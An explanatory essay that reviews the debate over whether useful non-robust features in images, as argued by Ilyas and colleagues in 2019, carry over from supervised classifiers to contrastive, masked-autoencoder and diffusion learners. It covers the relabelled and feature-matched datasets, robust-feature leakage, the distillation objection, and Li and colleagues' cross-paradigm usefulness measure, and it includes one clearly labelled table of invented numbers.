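# Whether non-robust features are useful across architectures and learning paradigms

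## How non-robust features are defined and isolated

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. For example, an image classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of a cat may label it "dog" after a change that a person wouldn't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies at least partly in the images, whereas researchers had at first mostly blamed defects in the models, caused by overfitting or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. In their account, natural images contain non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict the correct class well but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Their main evidence was that a classifier trained only on adversarially perturbed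 images whose labels look wrong to a person still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

Ilyas and colleagues ran that experiment on supervised image classifiers. Other researchers have since tried different architectures, data and methods that learn without labels, and they disagree about how broadly the result holds. Part of the disagreement comes from datasets that have similar names but were built differently, so the definitions and constructions need to be stated precisely.

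Researchers usually find adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD). Like ordinary training, PGD lowers a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer doesn't match a given label, but it adjusts the image's pixels instead of the network's weights. To turn the cat into a "dog", an attacker computes how each pixel affects the loss for the label "dog" and moves the image a small step in the direction that lowers it. If the image is now further from the original than an allowed distance ε, the attacker moves it back to that distance before taking the next step. Ilyas and colleagues measured distance in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. They set ε to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers that make up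 such an image, shifts each one by about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a task with two classes. An image x and its label y, which is either +1 or −1, come from a data distribution D. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a single number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over D; one of their examples is a measure of how furry the image is. For a positive number ρ, the feature is ρ-useful if

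$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho .$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the distribution. The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so its average is 0 for a feature unrelated to the label and 1 for a feature that matches the label perfectly. A feature that reliably has the opposite sign from the label becomes useful when its sign is flipped.

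A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for a positive γ, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma .$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes δ that the adversary may make to the image x, for instance all changes of ℓ2 length at most ε. The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that any of those changes can produce. The adversary chooses the worst change for each image separately, and the results are then averaged. A useful, non-robust feature has a correlation with the label clearly above zero on natural images, but it is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so its average correlation under attack is negative. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on Δ as well as on the images. Every useful feature is robust when the budget is zero, and none is when the budget is large enough to turn the cat into a dog.

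For a feature that is a plain weighted sum of pixels, the second formula has a simple solution, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out. Let a be the vector of weights and ‖a‖_Σ the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the dataset. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma},$$

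where ‖a‖_* is, for an ℓ2 budget, just the ordinary length of a. The subtracted term grows as the natural variation of the images along a shrinks. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label and the ratio of the two norms is 1. A budget of 0.5 brings the correlation down to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the feature is useful and non-robust. With a ratio of 0.2 the same feature would keep a correlation of 0.2 and count as robust.

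Goh then looked for such features in CIFAR-10's truck and frog images, using the singular vectors of the data, which are the independent directions along which the images vary. Fine, high-frequency patterns were both less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly useful and non-robust. Goh could construct a useful, non-robust feature by adding up many weak, fragile directions, each with the sign that agreed with the label, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. But Goh could also construct one by blending a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. This blend meets the definition, although only its robust part is predictive. Because the formulas are satisfied in both cases, it takes an experiment to distinguish them.

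CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class definitions have to be extended. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) does this by defining robustness separately for each class. A feature for class c is robust if it still correlates with c after the perturbation, and non-robust if it now correlates with some other class. Neither the two-class definitions nor this extension implies that every adversarial example works by altering useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not work this way, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs".

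### The relabelled datasets

In natural images, robust and non-robust features indicate the same class. A photograph of a cat has a cat's shape and, if Ilyas and colleagues are right, faint patterns typical of cats, so good accuracy on such photographs doesn't show which of the two a network uses. In the relabelled datasets, the two kinds of feature indicate different classes.

Both start from a source model, the network that supplies the gradients for PGD. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Take a training image x of a cat. For the dataset D_rand, one draws a target class t uniformly at random from the ten; say the draw gives "dog". PGD then searches for

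$$x_{adv}=\underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L_C(x',t),$$

the image within distance ε of the cat on which the source model C has the lowest loss L for the label "dog". The search runs for 100 steps of length 0.1, with the budget of 0.5. At the end the source model classifies the picture as a dog, and a person sees the same cat as before. The picture enters the new training set with the label "dog", and every other training image goes through the same procedure. About one draw in ten returns the image's own class, as pure chance requires, so the label has no connection with what the picture shows. Whatever links pictures to labels must have come in with the perturbation.

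A new network, the learner, is then trained from scratch on these pairs and tested on the original CIFAR-10 test images. Ilyas and colleagues report that it reaches 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the same kind of network trained on natural images and 10% for guessing.

The dataset D_det replaces the random draw with a fixed rule that changes class y to y + 1 and the last class to the first. In CIFAR-10's alphabetical class order, this rule relabels cats as deer. Any fixed reshuffling of the classes would work, though, so this example continues with cats relabeled as dogs. Every cat in the training set is then labeled "dog", which makes cat ears and whiskers reliable evidence for "dog". A learner that relied on them would label real cats as dogs and score below chance, but learners trained on D_det scored 43.7%.

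Ilyas and colleagues also found that these learners gave the shifted answer, "dog" for a real cat, on 16.2% of test images, so the shapes influenced their answers, but less than the faint patterns did. When the source model was adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed images to resist small changes, shifted answers outnumbered correct ones, 65.5% to 5.8%. PGD under the same budget could not add a strong non-robust signal through such a model, so the learners relied on the visible content of the images.

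D_det exists because robust features in D_rand can still help predict the assigned labels. For example, a robust feature might equal +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack might be able to shift it by 0.1. Under D_rand's random labels, the feature's correlation with the label starts at 0. The attack always shifts the feature towards the assigned label, which raises the correlation to 0.1, and a learner can exploit that. Under D_det's fixed label swap, the correlation starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong class.

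Goh confirmed the leak in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). A linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on D_rand, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on D_det. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches Ilyas and colleagues' D_rand result on a nine-class subset of ImageNet (87.9%), not their CIFAR-10 result of 63.3%. The leak is a larger share of the CIFAR-10 result. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, since a deep network might extract more from robust features than a linear model can. D_rand's score is therefore weaker evidence that non-robust features are useful than D_det's, even though it is higher.

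D_det also answers Goh's point about blended features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) notes that an attack on a blend would flip only its fragile, useless part. The robust part would stay attached to the wrong label, so a learner trained on D_det would fail on real images. The learners did not fail, so at least some of the features they learned were both fragile and predictive.

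The twenty-point gap between the two datasets is not a very reliable measurement, because Ilyas and colleagues chose training settings separately for each. They used random image augmentation for D_rand but not for D_det, and the learning rates differed. They also reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak, since held-out images from D_rand or D_det have the same altered labels as the training images and can't be used to decide when to stop.

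### The feature-matched dataset

The feature-matched non-robust dataset, D_NR, came out of a different experiment in the same 2019 paper. Ilyas and colleagues wanted training images that kept only the features a given model uses. In a deep network they took those features to be the activations of the penultimate layer, because the final layer does nothing more than combine them in a weighted sum. Writing F_C for the features of model C, they aimed for a new distribution D̂ with

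$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat D}[f(x)\cdot y]=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)\cdot y] & \text{if } f\in F_C\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every feature the model uses should stay as predictive as it was, and every other feature should predict nothing.

The cat now serves as raw material. Choose a particular photograph x of a dog from the training set, and independently draw another training image at random, in this case the cat. Let g(x) be the vector of penultimate activations that the source model computes for the dog. Starting from the cat, gradient descent changes the pixels to minimise

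$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 ,$$

the distance between the activations for the altered picture x_r and those for the dog. After 1,000 steps of length 0.1 the source model represents the cat picture much as it represents that one dog. The picture still tends to look like the cat, and it enters the dataset with the dog's label. Because the starting image has no relation to the label, its visible content predicts nothing on average.

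Ilyas and colleagues included D_NR as a control. A model trained on it reached 87.68% accuracy on natural test images, but its accuracy fell to zero under attack with a budget of 0.5. The same procedure with an adversarially trained source model produced a dataset on which ordinary training gave 85.40% accuracy on natural images and 21.85% under the same attack.

The optimisation can also start from random Gaussian noise, using 10,000 steps instead of 1,000. Accuracy then drops to 45.60%, about half of what it is when starting from images. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this is likely due to a distributional shift, since the training images made from noise look nothing like the photographs in the test set. With the adversarially trained source model, starting from noise lowered accuracy only from 85.40% to 84.10%, and the noise did turn into recognisable pictures. How well a learner can use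 non-robust features therefore depends a good deal on the images that contain them, even when the source model and test set stay the same.

| CIFAR-10 training set | Start | What the optimisation aims for | ℓ2 limit | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | – | – | – | – | 95.3% |
| D_rand | the image itself | a class drawn at random | 0.5 | 100 | 63.3% |
| D_det | the image itself | a class fixed by the true class | 0.5 | 100 | 43.7% |
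| D_NR, from images | a random training image | another image's activations | none given | 1,000 | 87.68% |
| D_NR, from noise | Gaussian noise | another image's activations | none given | 10,000 | 45.60% |

Results on D_NR do not automatically carry over to the relabelled datasets, or the reverse, because the datasets are built differently. For D_rand and D_det, PGD only has to raise one class's score above the others. The optimisation for D_NR copies a whole vector of activations from a specific photograph, so it can pass on much more of what the source model computes about that photograph. It also has no stated limit on how much the image may change. D_NR pairs its starting images with labels at random, so it lacks the safeguard of D_det, where robust features predict the wrong class. Some of the 87.68% accuracy on D_NR could therefore come from leakage of the kind Goh found in D_rand.

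The notation can be confusing because Ilyas and colleagues use D_NR for the feature-matched dataset in their main text but for the relabelled datasets in their pseudocode. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later built a feature-matched dataset to test other learning methods. They limited the change to each image to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, which left less scope than the 2019 procedure for matching the target's activations.

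### Four ways to learn from the images, and the linear probe

All the accuracies so far come from supervised learning. The network receives an image with its label, computes a score for each class, and adjusts its weights to raise the score of the labelled class. Labels are used from the start, and any pattern that correlates with them lowers the loss, however faint it is. Li and colleagues compared supervised learning with three self-supervised methods, which use only the images to train an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a vector of features.

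SimCLR is a contrastive method, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. Random transformations such as cropping and colour changes produce two views of each image in a batch. The encoder turns each view into a vector, and a small additional network, the projector, maps that vector to a projection z. The loss for one view is

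$$-\log\frac{\exp(s(z,z')/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s(z,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where z′ is the projection of the other view of the same image, s measures similarity, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. The sum runs over z′ and the projections of other images. The loss falls as the two views of one image move together and away from everything else, which is also how *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes the objective. What the encoder has to keep is whatever identifies an image after cropping and recolouring, and class names play no part.

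In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a masked autoencoder (MAE) by cutting each image into patches and hiding a large share of them at random, for example 75%. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a lightweight decoder tries to reconstruct the missing pixels from the encoder's output. The reconstruction error is the training signal.

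A denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) learns to remove noise. As *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) sets out, each forward step shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise,

$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal N\big(x_t;\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\,\beta_t I\big),$$

where β_t sets the amount of noise at step t, until little of the picture remains. A network ε_θ receives the noisy image x_t and the step number and predicts the noise ε that went in. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) gives the training loss as the distance ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖. Predicting the noise is easier than predicting the clean image, according to *Generative Models* (2026), because the noise has the same simple distribution at every step, while the image lies more and more deeply buried. In its unconditioned form the model trains without labels, and its purpose is to generate images. To get features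 for classification out of it, Li and colleagues averaged the activations of one intermediate layer of the denoising network.

A linear probe makes these encoders comparable. The experimenter freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on labelled images to predict the class from the encoder's output. Because the encoder is frozen, the probe can reweight what it supplies but cannot restore a pattern it has discarded. This works well on natural images. Chen and colleagues' linear classifier on SimCLR features reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a supervised ResNet-50.

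Li and colleagues trained each probe on the same dataset as its encoder and tested it on natural images. With D_NR, a self-supervised encoder therefore learns from the altered pictures without labels. The labels, such as "dog" on a cat picture, are used only afterwards, to train the probe on fixed vectors. Because the four methods differ in accuracy even on natural CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues divide each method's accuracy by its accuracy after natural training. They call this ratio relative usefulness.

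## The view that non-robust features belong to the data

Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features belong to the data because learners trained on altered images with wrong-looking labels could still classify ordinary photographs. A network can reliably classify new photographs better than chance only if it has learned something that holds for natural photographs. Learning from the visible content of D_det would lead to wrong answers, so the learner's 43.7% accuracy must come from the perturbations, which must contain patterns that also appear in real photographs of the assigned class.

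Engstrom and colleagues support this by considering what would happen if adversarial examples were only defects of the source model. Suppose the source model gives a large weight to a pattern f that is unrelated to the class of a natural image. An attacker could then produce an image labeled "dog" by making f slightly positive and one labeled "cat" by making it slightly negative. A learner trained on these images would rely on f, because f predicts their labels, and would then fail on natural photographs, where f predicts nothing. The actual learners did not fail, and Ilyas and colleagues take this as evidence against theories in which adversarial examples result from overfitting alone.

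*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reproduced the basic effect with a separate implementation. But Ilyas and colleagues' finding that learners favour the faint patterns over the visible content depends on the attack and the training set-up. Nakkiran built a version of D_det with a smaller network and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, five times the original. The learner gave the correct answer on 33.2% of natural test images and the shifted answer on 27.3%. With an attack that instead limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255, the correct answers fell to 23.7% and the shifted ones rose to 40.4%. Accuracy was still well above the 10% expected from guessing, but this second learner relied more on the visible content than on the faint patterns.

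### The check on CIFAR-10.1

In a 2019 Reddit thread about the paper, one reader doubted that the patterns held for natural images in general. The reader thought they might help only on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and that such a surprising claim needed stronger evidence. The paper's first author, posting as andrew_ilyas, replied that one could say the same of any classifier evaluated on a test set. He then tested the learners on CIFAR-10.1, a set of images that Recht and colleagues had collected independently to check whether CIFAR-10 classifiers were overfitting to the usual test images.

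The learner trained on D_det reached 44% on CIFAR-10.1, almost exactly its score on the original test set. The learner trained on D_rand reached 55%, about eight points below its original 63.3%. Ordinary classifiers also lose accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and Recht and colleagues had found a linear relationship between their accuracy on the two test sets. Both learners did better than that relationship predicts. Ilyas and colleagues describe the check as partly a safeguard against settings that happened to suit the original test images, which was a risk because they had chosen learning rates and batch sizes by trying many combinations.

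We cannot tell from CIFAR-10.1 what the patterns are, however. Another reader in the thread suggested that they might come from the way people take photographs. If photographers use macro mode for insects, the mode could leave a faint trace that predicts "insect" without being part of any insect. Such a trace would help on both test sets, and it would count as a useful feature under the 2019 definition, which requires only a correlation with the label over the distribution. In the same thread, Ilyas said that he meant the distribution of all CIFAR-10 images, and that the theory did not cover other datasets. "Belonging to the data" therefore means belonging to the whole process that produced the images, including cameras and image processing.

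*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the larger, robust patterns that people recognise in images, and not only to statistical artefacts of a dataset. If so, at least some of these features should appear wherever the larger patterns do.

### Leakage and distillation

Leakage of robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the accuracy on D_rand, but it did not show up on D_det. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on D_det. Engstrom and colleagues still regard D_rand as evidence that standard attacks change real features, but they rely on D_det to argue that non-robust features are enough on their own.

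*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) offers a different explanation, which also applies to D_det. A trained model determined the perturbations, so the image-label pairs contain some information about what that model learned, and a new model can recover it. This is a form of distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce what an existing one has learned. On this reading, the new model can do well on real photographs because the source model did, and the perturbations are just one way to transfer what the source model learned.

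To show that perturbations weren't necessary, Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He relabelled the 50,000 training images with this network's predictions and threw away every image it had classified correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set.

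Wallace also trained a network to classify handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled an "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing and these labels, classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. In a third experiment, he randomly labeled 32 random points in a square, trained a small network to fit them, and trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Because the labels were random, there was no real pattern to learn, so the second network could only have recovered part of the first one's decision boundary.

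Engstrom and colleagues accept that distillation takes place, but they argue that it supports their view. The learner can't just be copying the source model's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. The learner must be picking up features from the source model, and features that were useless on natural photographs would not help it classify natural photographs. In their example, a source model associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A learner trained on that mistake picks up the same association, which helps on the test set because many real frogs appear against green. They add that training on labels that match the source model's predictions isn't enough to recover that model, since Nakkiran's specially constructed perturbations also had matching labels and a learner gained nothing useful from them.

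This reply works for the photographs and the digits, where Wallace tested on images that neither network had trained on. It doesn't work for his random points, because he tested on the same points that the first network had memorised. That experiment shows that a learner can recover a model's arbitrary choices, but not that those choices would help with new data.

Wallace's photographs also differ from D_det because his wrong labels depended on what each picture looked like to the source model. A model trained on them could therefore still learn something true from the visible content, such as the link between green and frogs. In D_det every cat is labeled "dog" whatever it looks like, so only the perturbation can carry correct information about dogs. Wallace's objection therefore does not refute the existence of useful non-robust features. It does show that the source model determines which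 of them enter the dataset, and in 2019 the source models were all supervised classifiers.

### What the view predicts for other models

If non-robust features belong to the distribution, two classifiers trained on separate samples of it should learn similar ones. An adversarial example made for one classifier should then often fool the other, because it alters a pattern that both use. Researchers had already observed this transfer, and Ilyas and colleagues offer shared non-robust features as an explanation. As support, they report that among five architectures, those that learned more from D_det were also easier to fool with the source model's adversarial examples. Their prediction concerns separate samples of one distribution, such as two halves of CIFAR-10, so it doesn't extend to a network trained on a different collection of images.

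Changing the data should also change how vulnerable a network is, even if the training method stays the same. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with their dataset that was meant to keep only robust features, which they had built using an adversarially trained model. A network trained on it in the ordinary way classified 48.20% of test images correctly under attack with a budget of 0.25, compared with 4.49% for one trained the same way on natural images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no standard ingredient of training, such as the architecture or the optimiser, makes networks vulnerable on every dataset. Li and colleagues later found only limited robustness in such a network using AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks. However, they limited the change to each pixel value, whereas the 2019 experiments limited the ℓ2 distance, so the two results aren't quite comparable.

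If non-robust features belong to the data, robust training should also lower accuracy, because a network that ignores these features loses useful information. The adversarially trained network did score lower on natural images, at 90.83% compared with 95.25% for ordinary training.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical case in which the data alone determine the vulnerability. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ\* and covariance Σ\*. The covariance describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. A classifier that fits this distribution by maximum likelihood, given enough data, learns the true μ\* and Σ\*, so it has no errors for an attacker to exploit. An attacker who pays a penalty C for large changes can still increase its loss by

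$$\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\Big)^2-d,$$

where σ_i is the variance along the i-th independent direction and C is large enough to keep every Cσ_i above 1.

With two directions and C set to 3, the increase is 2 × 1.5² − 2 = 2.5 if both variances are 1. If the variances are 1.5 and 0.5, their total is the same, but the increase is about 1.65 + 9 − 2 = 8.65. Most of it comes from the narrow direction, where a step that is short in ordinary distance is long compared with how much the inputs vary. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. In this model, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the shape of the data and the distance that limits the attacker, and collecting more data wouldn't remove it. Photographs are far more complicated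 than two Gaussians, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much of real networks' vulnerability it explains.

### Where the learner comes in

Ilyas and colleagues claim that useful non-robust features are enough to keep models vulnerable to adversarial examples unless training discourages models from using them. They say their findings leave room for causes other than the data, and they cite Nakkiran's perturbations, which exploit no useful features, as an example. Engstrom and colleagues add that a feature's presence in the data doesn't mean every model will learn it, and that perhaps only certain architectures can.

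The formal definition measures a feature's usefulness by 𝔼[y·f(x)], which depends on the function f, the images and their labels, and has the same value whether or not any network computes f. This makes the definition easy to satisfy. A commenter in the Reddit thread pointed out that a trained classifier is itself a function of the image, so any accurate but fragile classifier proves that a useful, non-robust feature exists. Ilyas agreed, but replied that a feature's existence is different from a network's use of it.

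To get from existence to use, Ilyas and colleagues need an assumption about training. They describe a classifier as a weighted sum of features from some set F, plus a constant b, and in the simplest case its training loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_{f\in F} w_f\,f(x)\Big)\Big].$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the weight w_f is −𝔼[y·f(x)], the negative of the feature's usefulness. Each step of gradient descent therefore raises a feature's weight in proportion to its usefulness. If furriness and a faint pixel pattern both have a correlation of 0.3 with the label, their weights rise by the same amount, even though an attacker can easily erase the pixel pattern. This is why Ilyas and colleagues, in their introduction, call adversarial vulnerability a consequence of "the dominant supervised learning paradigm".

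The derivation needs the label y in the loss, but contrastive learning, masked autoencoders and diffusion models train their encoders without it. A faint pattern in the images still has a correlation of 0.3 with the label "dog", but nothing in the loss directly rewards the encoder for keeping it. The encoder will keep the pattern if it helps with matching two crops of a photograph, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. The 2019 theory gives no way to tell whether the pattern helps with these tasks.

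The paper's wording allows a broad and a narrow prediction for these learners. Ilyas and colleagues call the features "inherent to the data distribution" and write that vulnerability doesn't come from a specific model class or training method. This suggests that any method that learns good representations of natural images should also find non-robust features useful. Li and colleagues read the theory this way, as explaining vulnerability purely by the data, and they expected other learning methods to form good representations from non-robust features if these were as useful as natural ones. The introduction and derivation in Ilyas and colleagues' paper support only the narrower prediction that supervised classifiers will use non-robust features. If self-supervised encoders learn little from non-robust data, that counts against the broad prediction, but the narrow one could still be true.

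## The view that they are shortcuts of one learning paradigm

Li and colleagues found the 2019 conclusion hard to believe because of how the features look. When the feature-matching procedure starts from noise and copies the activations of an adversarially trained model, it produces pictures with distinguishable edges and sensible colour combinations. With an ordinary source model, the result still looks like noise to a person. It is unsurprising that edges help to classify a dog, but odd that these noise-like patterns help too. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns help only under the kind of training that produced them, and call them "paradigm-wise shortcuts".

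### The backdoor analogy

Li and colleagues start from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a network's training data. An attacker might add a small yellow square to some of the images and label all of those images "dog". The trained network then classifies any image with the square as "dog". The square predicts the label perfectly in the tampered images, though it has nothing to do with dogs. They infer that a feature can be useful for classification without being "truly useful".

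A supervised loss rewards any such pattern, but other objectives are more selective. A masked autoencoder filling in a dog's hidden ear can use the visible part of the dog's head but not a yellow square in the corner. Li and colleagues therefore expect truly useful features, such as the ones people rely on, to work in many paradigms. Because supervised, contrastive, masked and diffusion training all produce good representations from natural images, they expected all four to learn from useful non-robust features as well.

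The 2019 experiments couldn't rule out a shortcut of this kind, because the network that supplied the features and the network that learned from them were both supervised classifiers. Li and colleagues warn that when feature learning and evaluation share an objective, a quirk of that objective can look like information about the images.

The analogy is weaker than this warning. Ordinary photographs don't contain the attacker's yellow square, so the square isn't useful by the 2019 definition. A network that relied on it would gain no accuracy on clean test images, whereas the learners trained on D_det did.

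A closer comparison is a pattern that occurs in photographs but isn't part of the object, like the green backgrounds behind frogs. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) links non-robust features to shortcuts in this sense. It quotes a standard definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that works on ordinary benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. Li and colleagues' shortcuts instead fail when the training objective changes and the test images stay the same. Green backgrounds are a shortcut in the standard sense, because a network that relies on them will fail on a frog photographed on a white table. But they might well work in every paradigm, since masked autoencoders and diffusion models have to learn about backgrounds, which fill much of the picture. Success in many paradigms therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature belongs to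 the object.

### Features as filters

In the 2019 definition, a feature turns an image into one number, such as a furriness score. Li and colleagues instead define a feature as a filter g that turns an image into another image. A filter might keep only the edges of a photograph or only its colours. The new definition suits their purpose because every kind of encoder can train on filtered images. Some training methods crop the image or hide part of it, which is impossible with a single number.

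A learning paradigm T is a training algorithm with its own loss L_T. Training on filtered images gives the encoder

$$f_T^{(g)}=\underset{f}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L_T(f(g(x)),\,y)\big].$$

For the self-supervised methods, the loss simply ignores the label y. A linear probe p then predicts the class from the encoder's output, and the paradigm-wise usefulness of g is the best accuracy that any such probe reaches:

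$$U(g,D,T)=\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbf 1\big[\,p(f_T^{(g)}(x))=y\,\big].$$

The term in bold equals 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The filter appears in the first formula but not in the second, so an encoder trained on edge drawings is applied to whole photographs. The formula also uses the best probe for natural images, whereas the probes in the experiments were trained on the altered images, which is a harder test.

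With U(D, T) for the accuracy after training on unfiltered images, relative usefulness is

$$RU(g,D,T)=\frac{U(g,D,T)}{U(D,T)}.$$

Cross-paradigm usefulness is the lowest score over a set of paradigms 𝒯, in either the absolute or the relative version:

$$CU_{\mathcal T}(g,D)=\min_{T\in\mathcal T}U(g,D,T),\qquad CRU_{\mathcal T}(g,D)=\min_{T\in\mathcal T}RU(g,D,T).$$

Li and colleagues describe the 2019 definition as the special case in which the paradigm is supervised learning. That description fits the 2019 experiments, in which the experimenters trained a network on altered images and tested it on natural ones, but not the 2019 definition itself, which involves no training. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the same pattern can be useful for one learning method and nearly useless for another.

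The new measure also depends on how much the filtered images differ from natural ones. By this measure, the same source model's features would be about half as useful in the version of D_NR that Ilyas and colleagues built from noise instead of images.

Li and colleagues' own filter is the feature-matching procedure, which adds a dog's faint patterns to another picture, such as the cat, rather than isolating them. A supervised model can learn from the labels that the cat is irrelevant, because cats appear with every label about equally often. A self-supervised encoder trains without labels, and the cat is by far the most prominent thing in the picture. A low score could therefore mean that the patterns contain little information, or that the encoder mostly captured the cat instead.

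### An example with invented numbers

Suppose four methods each train on natural CIFAR-10 images, on images reduced to their edges, and on images in which only faint patterns predict the class. The accuracies below are made up.

| Training method | Natural images | Edges only | Relative usefulness | Faint patterns only | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95% | 85.5% | 0.90 | 76% | 0.80 |
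| Contrastive | 90% | 76.5% | 0.85 | 36% | 0.40 |
| Masked | 60% | 48% | 0.80 | 27% | 0.45 |
| Diffusion | 90% | 81% | 0.90 | 45% | 0.50 |

In absolute terms, the lowest accuracy for the faint patterns is the masked autoencoder's 27%, but that method only reached 60% on natural images. Dividing by the natural accuracy gives 27/60 = 0.45, so the contrastive score of 36/90 = 0.40 is now the lowest. The cross-paradigm relative usefulness is 0.40 for the faint patterns and 0.80 for the edges. (Li and colleagues' measured values on CIFAR-10 were 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones.)

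Even a completely useless feature would score above zero. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, which is a score of 10/90, or 0.11, under the contrastive method and 10/60, or 0.17, under the masked one. A score of 0.40 is above both, so the faint patterns in the example are of some use to these learners, though not much.

### Whether the lowest score should decide

Adding a paradigm to the set can lower the minimum but never raise it, so fewer features count as truly useful as the list of objectives grows. If an encoder learned nothing about a feature from just one objective, that feature would be disqualified. Li and colleagues ask for a "diverse" set without saying what qualifies a paradigm for it, though their text suggests that the method should learn good representations from natural images.

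Contrastive learning meets that condition but still has gaps. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learned by Contrastive Learning?*, note that its representations perform very well across many tasks but sometimes fail to capture important features. The features it misses depend partly on which random transformations the experimenter chooses. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so an encoder can match them by colour alone. *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects* (2024) reports that methods of this type tend to learn texture or colour at the expense of categories. Changing the colours of each crop at random, as SimCLR does, prevents this but also trains the encoder to ignore colour. In a dataset of ripe and unripe tomatoes, colour would be the best feature for telling them apart, yet it might score low under SimCLR because of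 a transformation chosen for other reasons.

Li and colleagues would probably answer that they introduced the relative scores to keep a weak method from dominating the minimum. They could add that robust features scored well in all four paradigms, so the standard can be met. The relative scores help when a method is weak overall, like the masked autoencoder in the invented example, but not when a method is strong overall and neglects one particular feature, as SimCLR might with the tomatoes.

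Still, their main result doesn't depend on using the minimum. They report that non-robust features did much worse than robust ones under all three self-supervised methods, so an average would rank the two the same way. In the invented example, the averages are 0.54 for the faint patterns and 0.86 for the edges.

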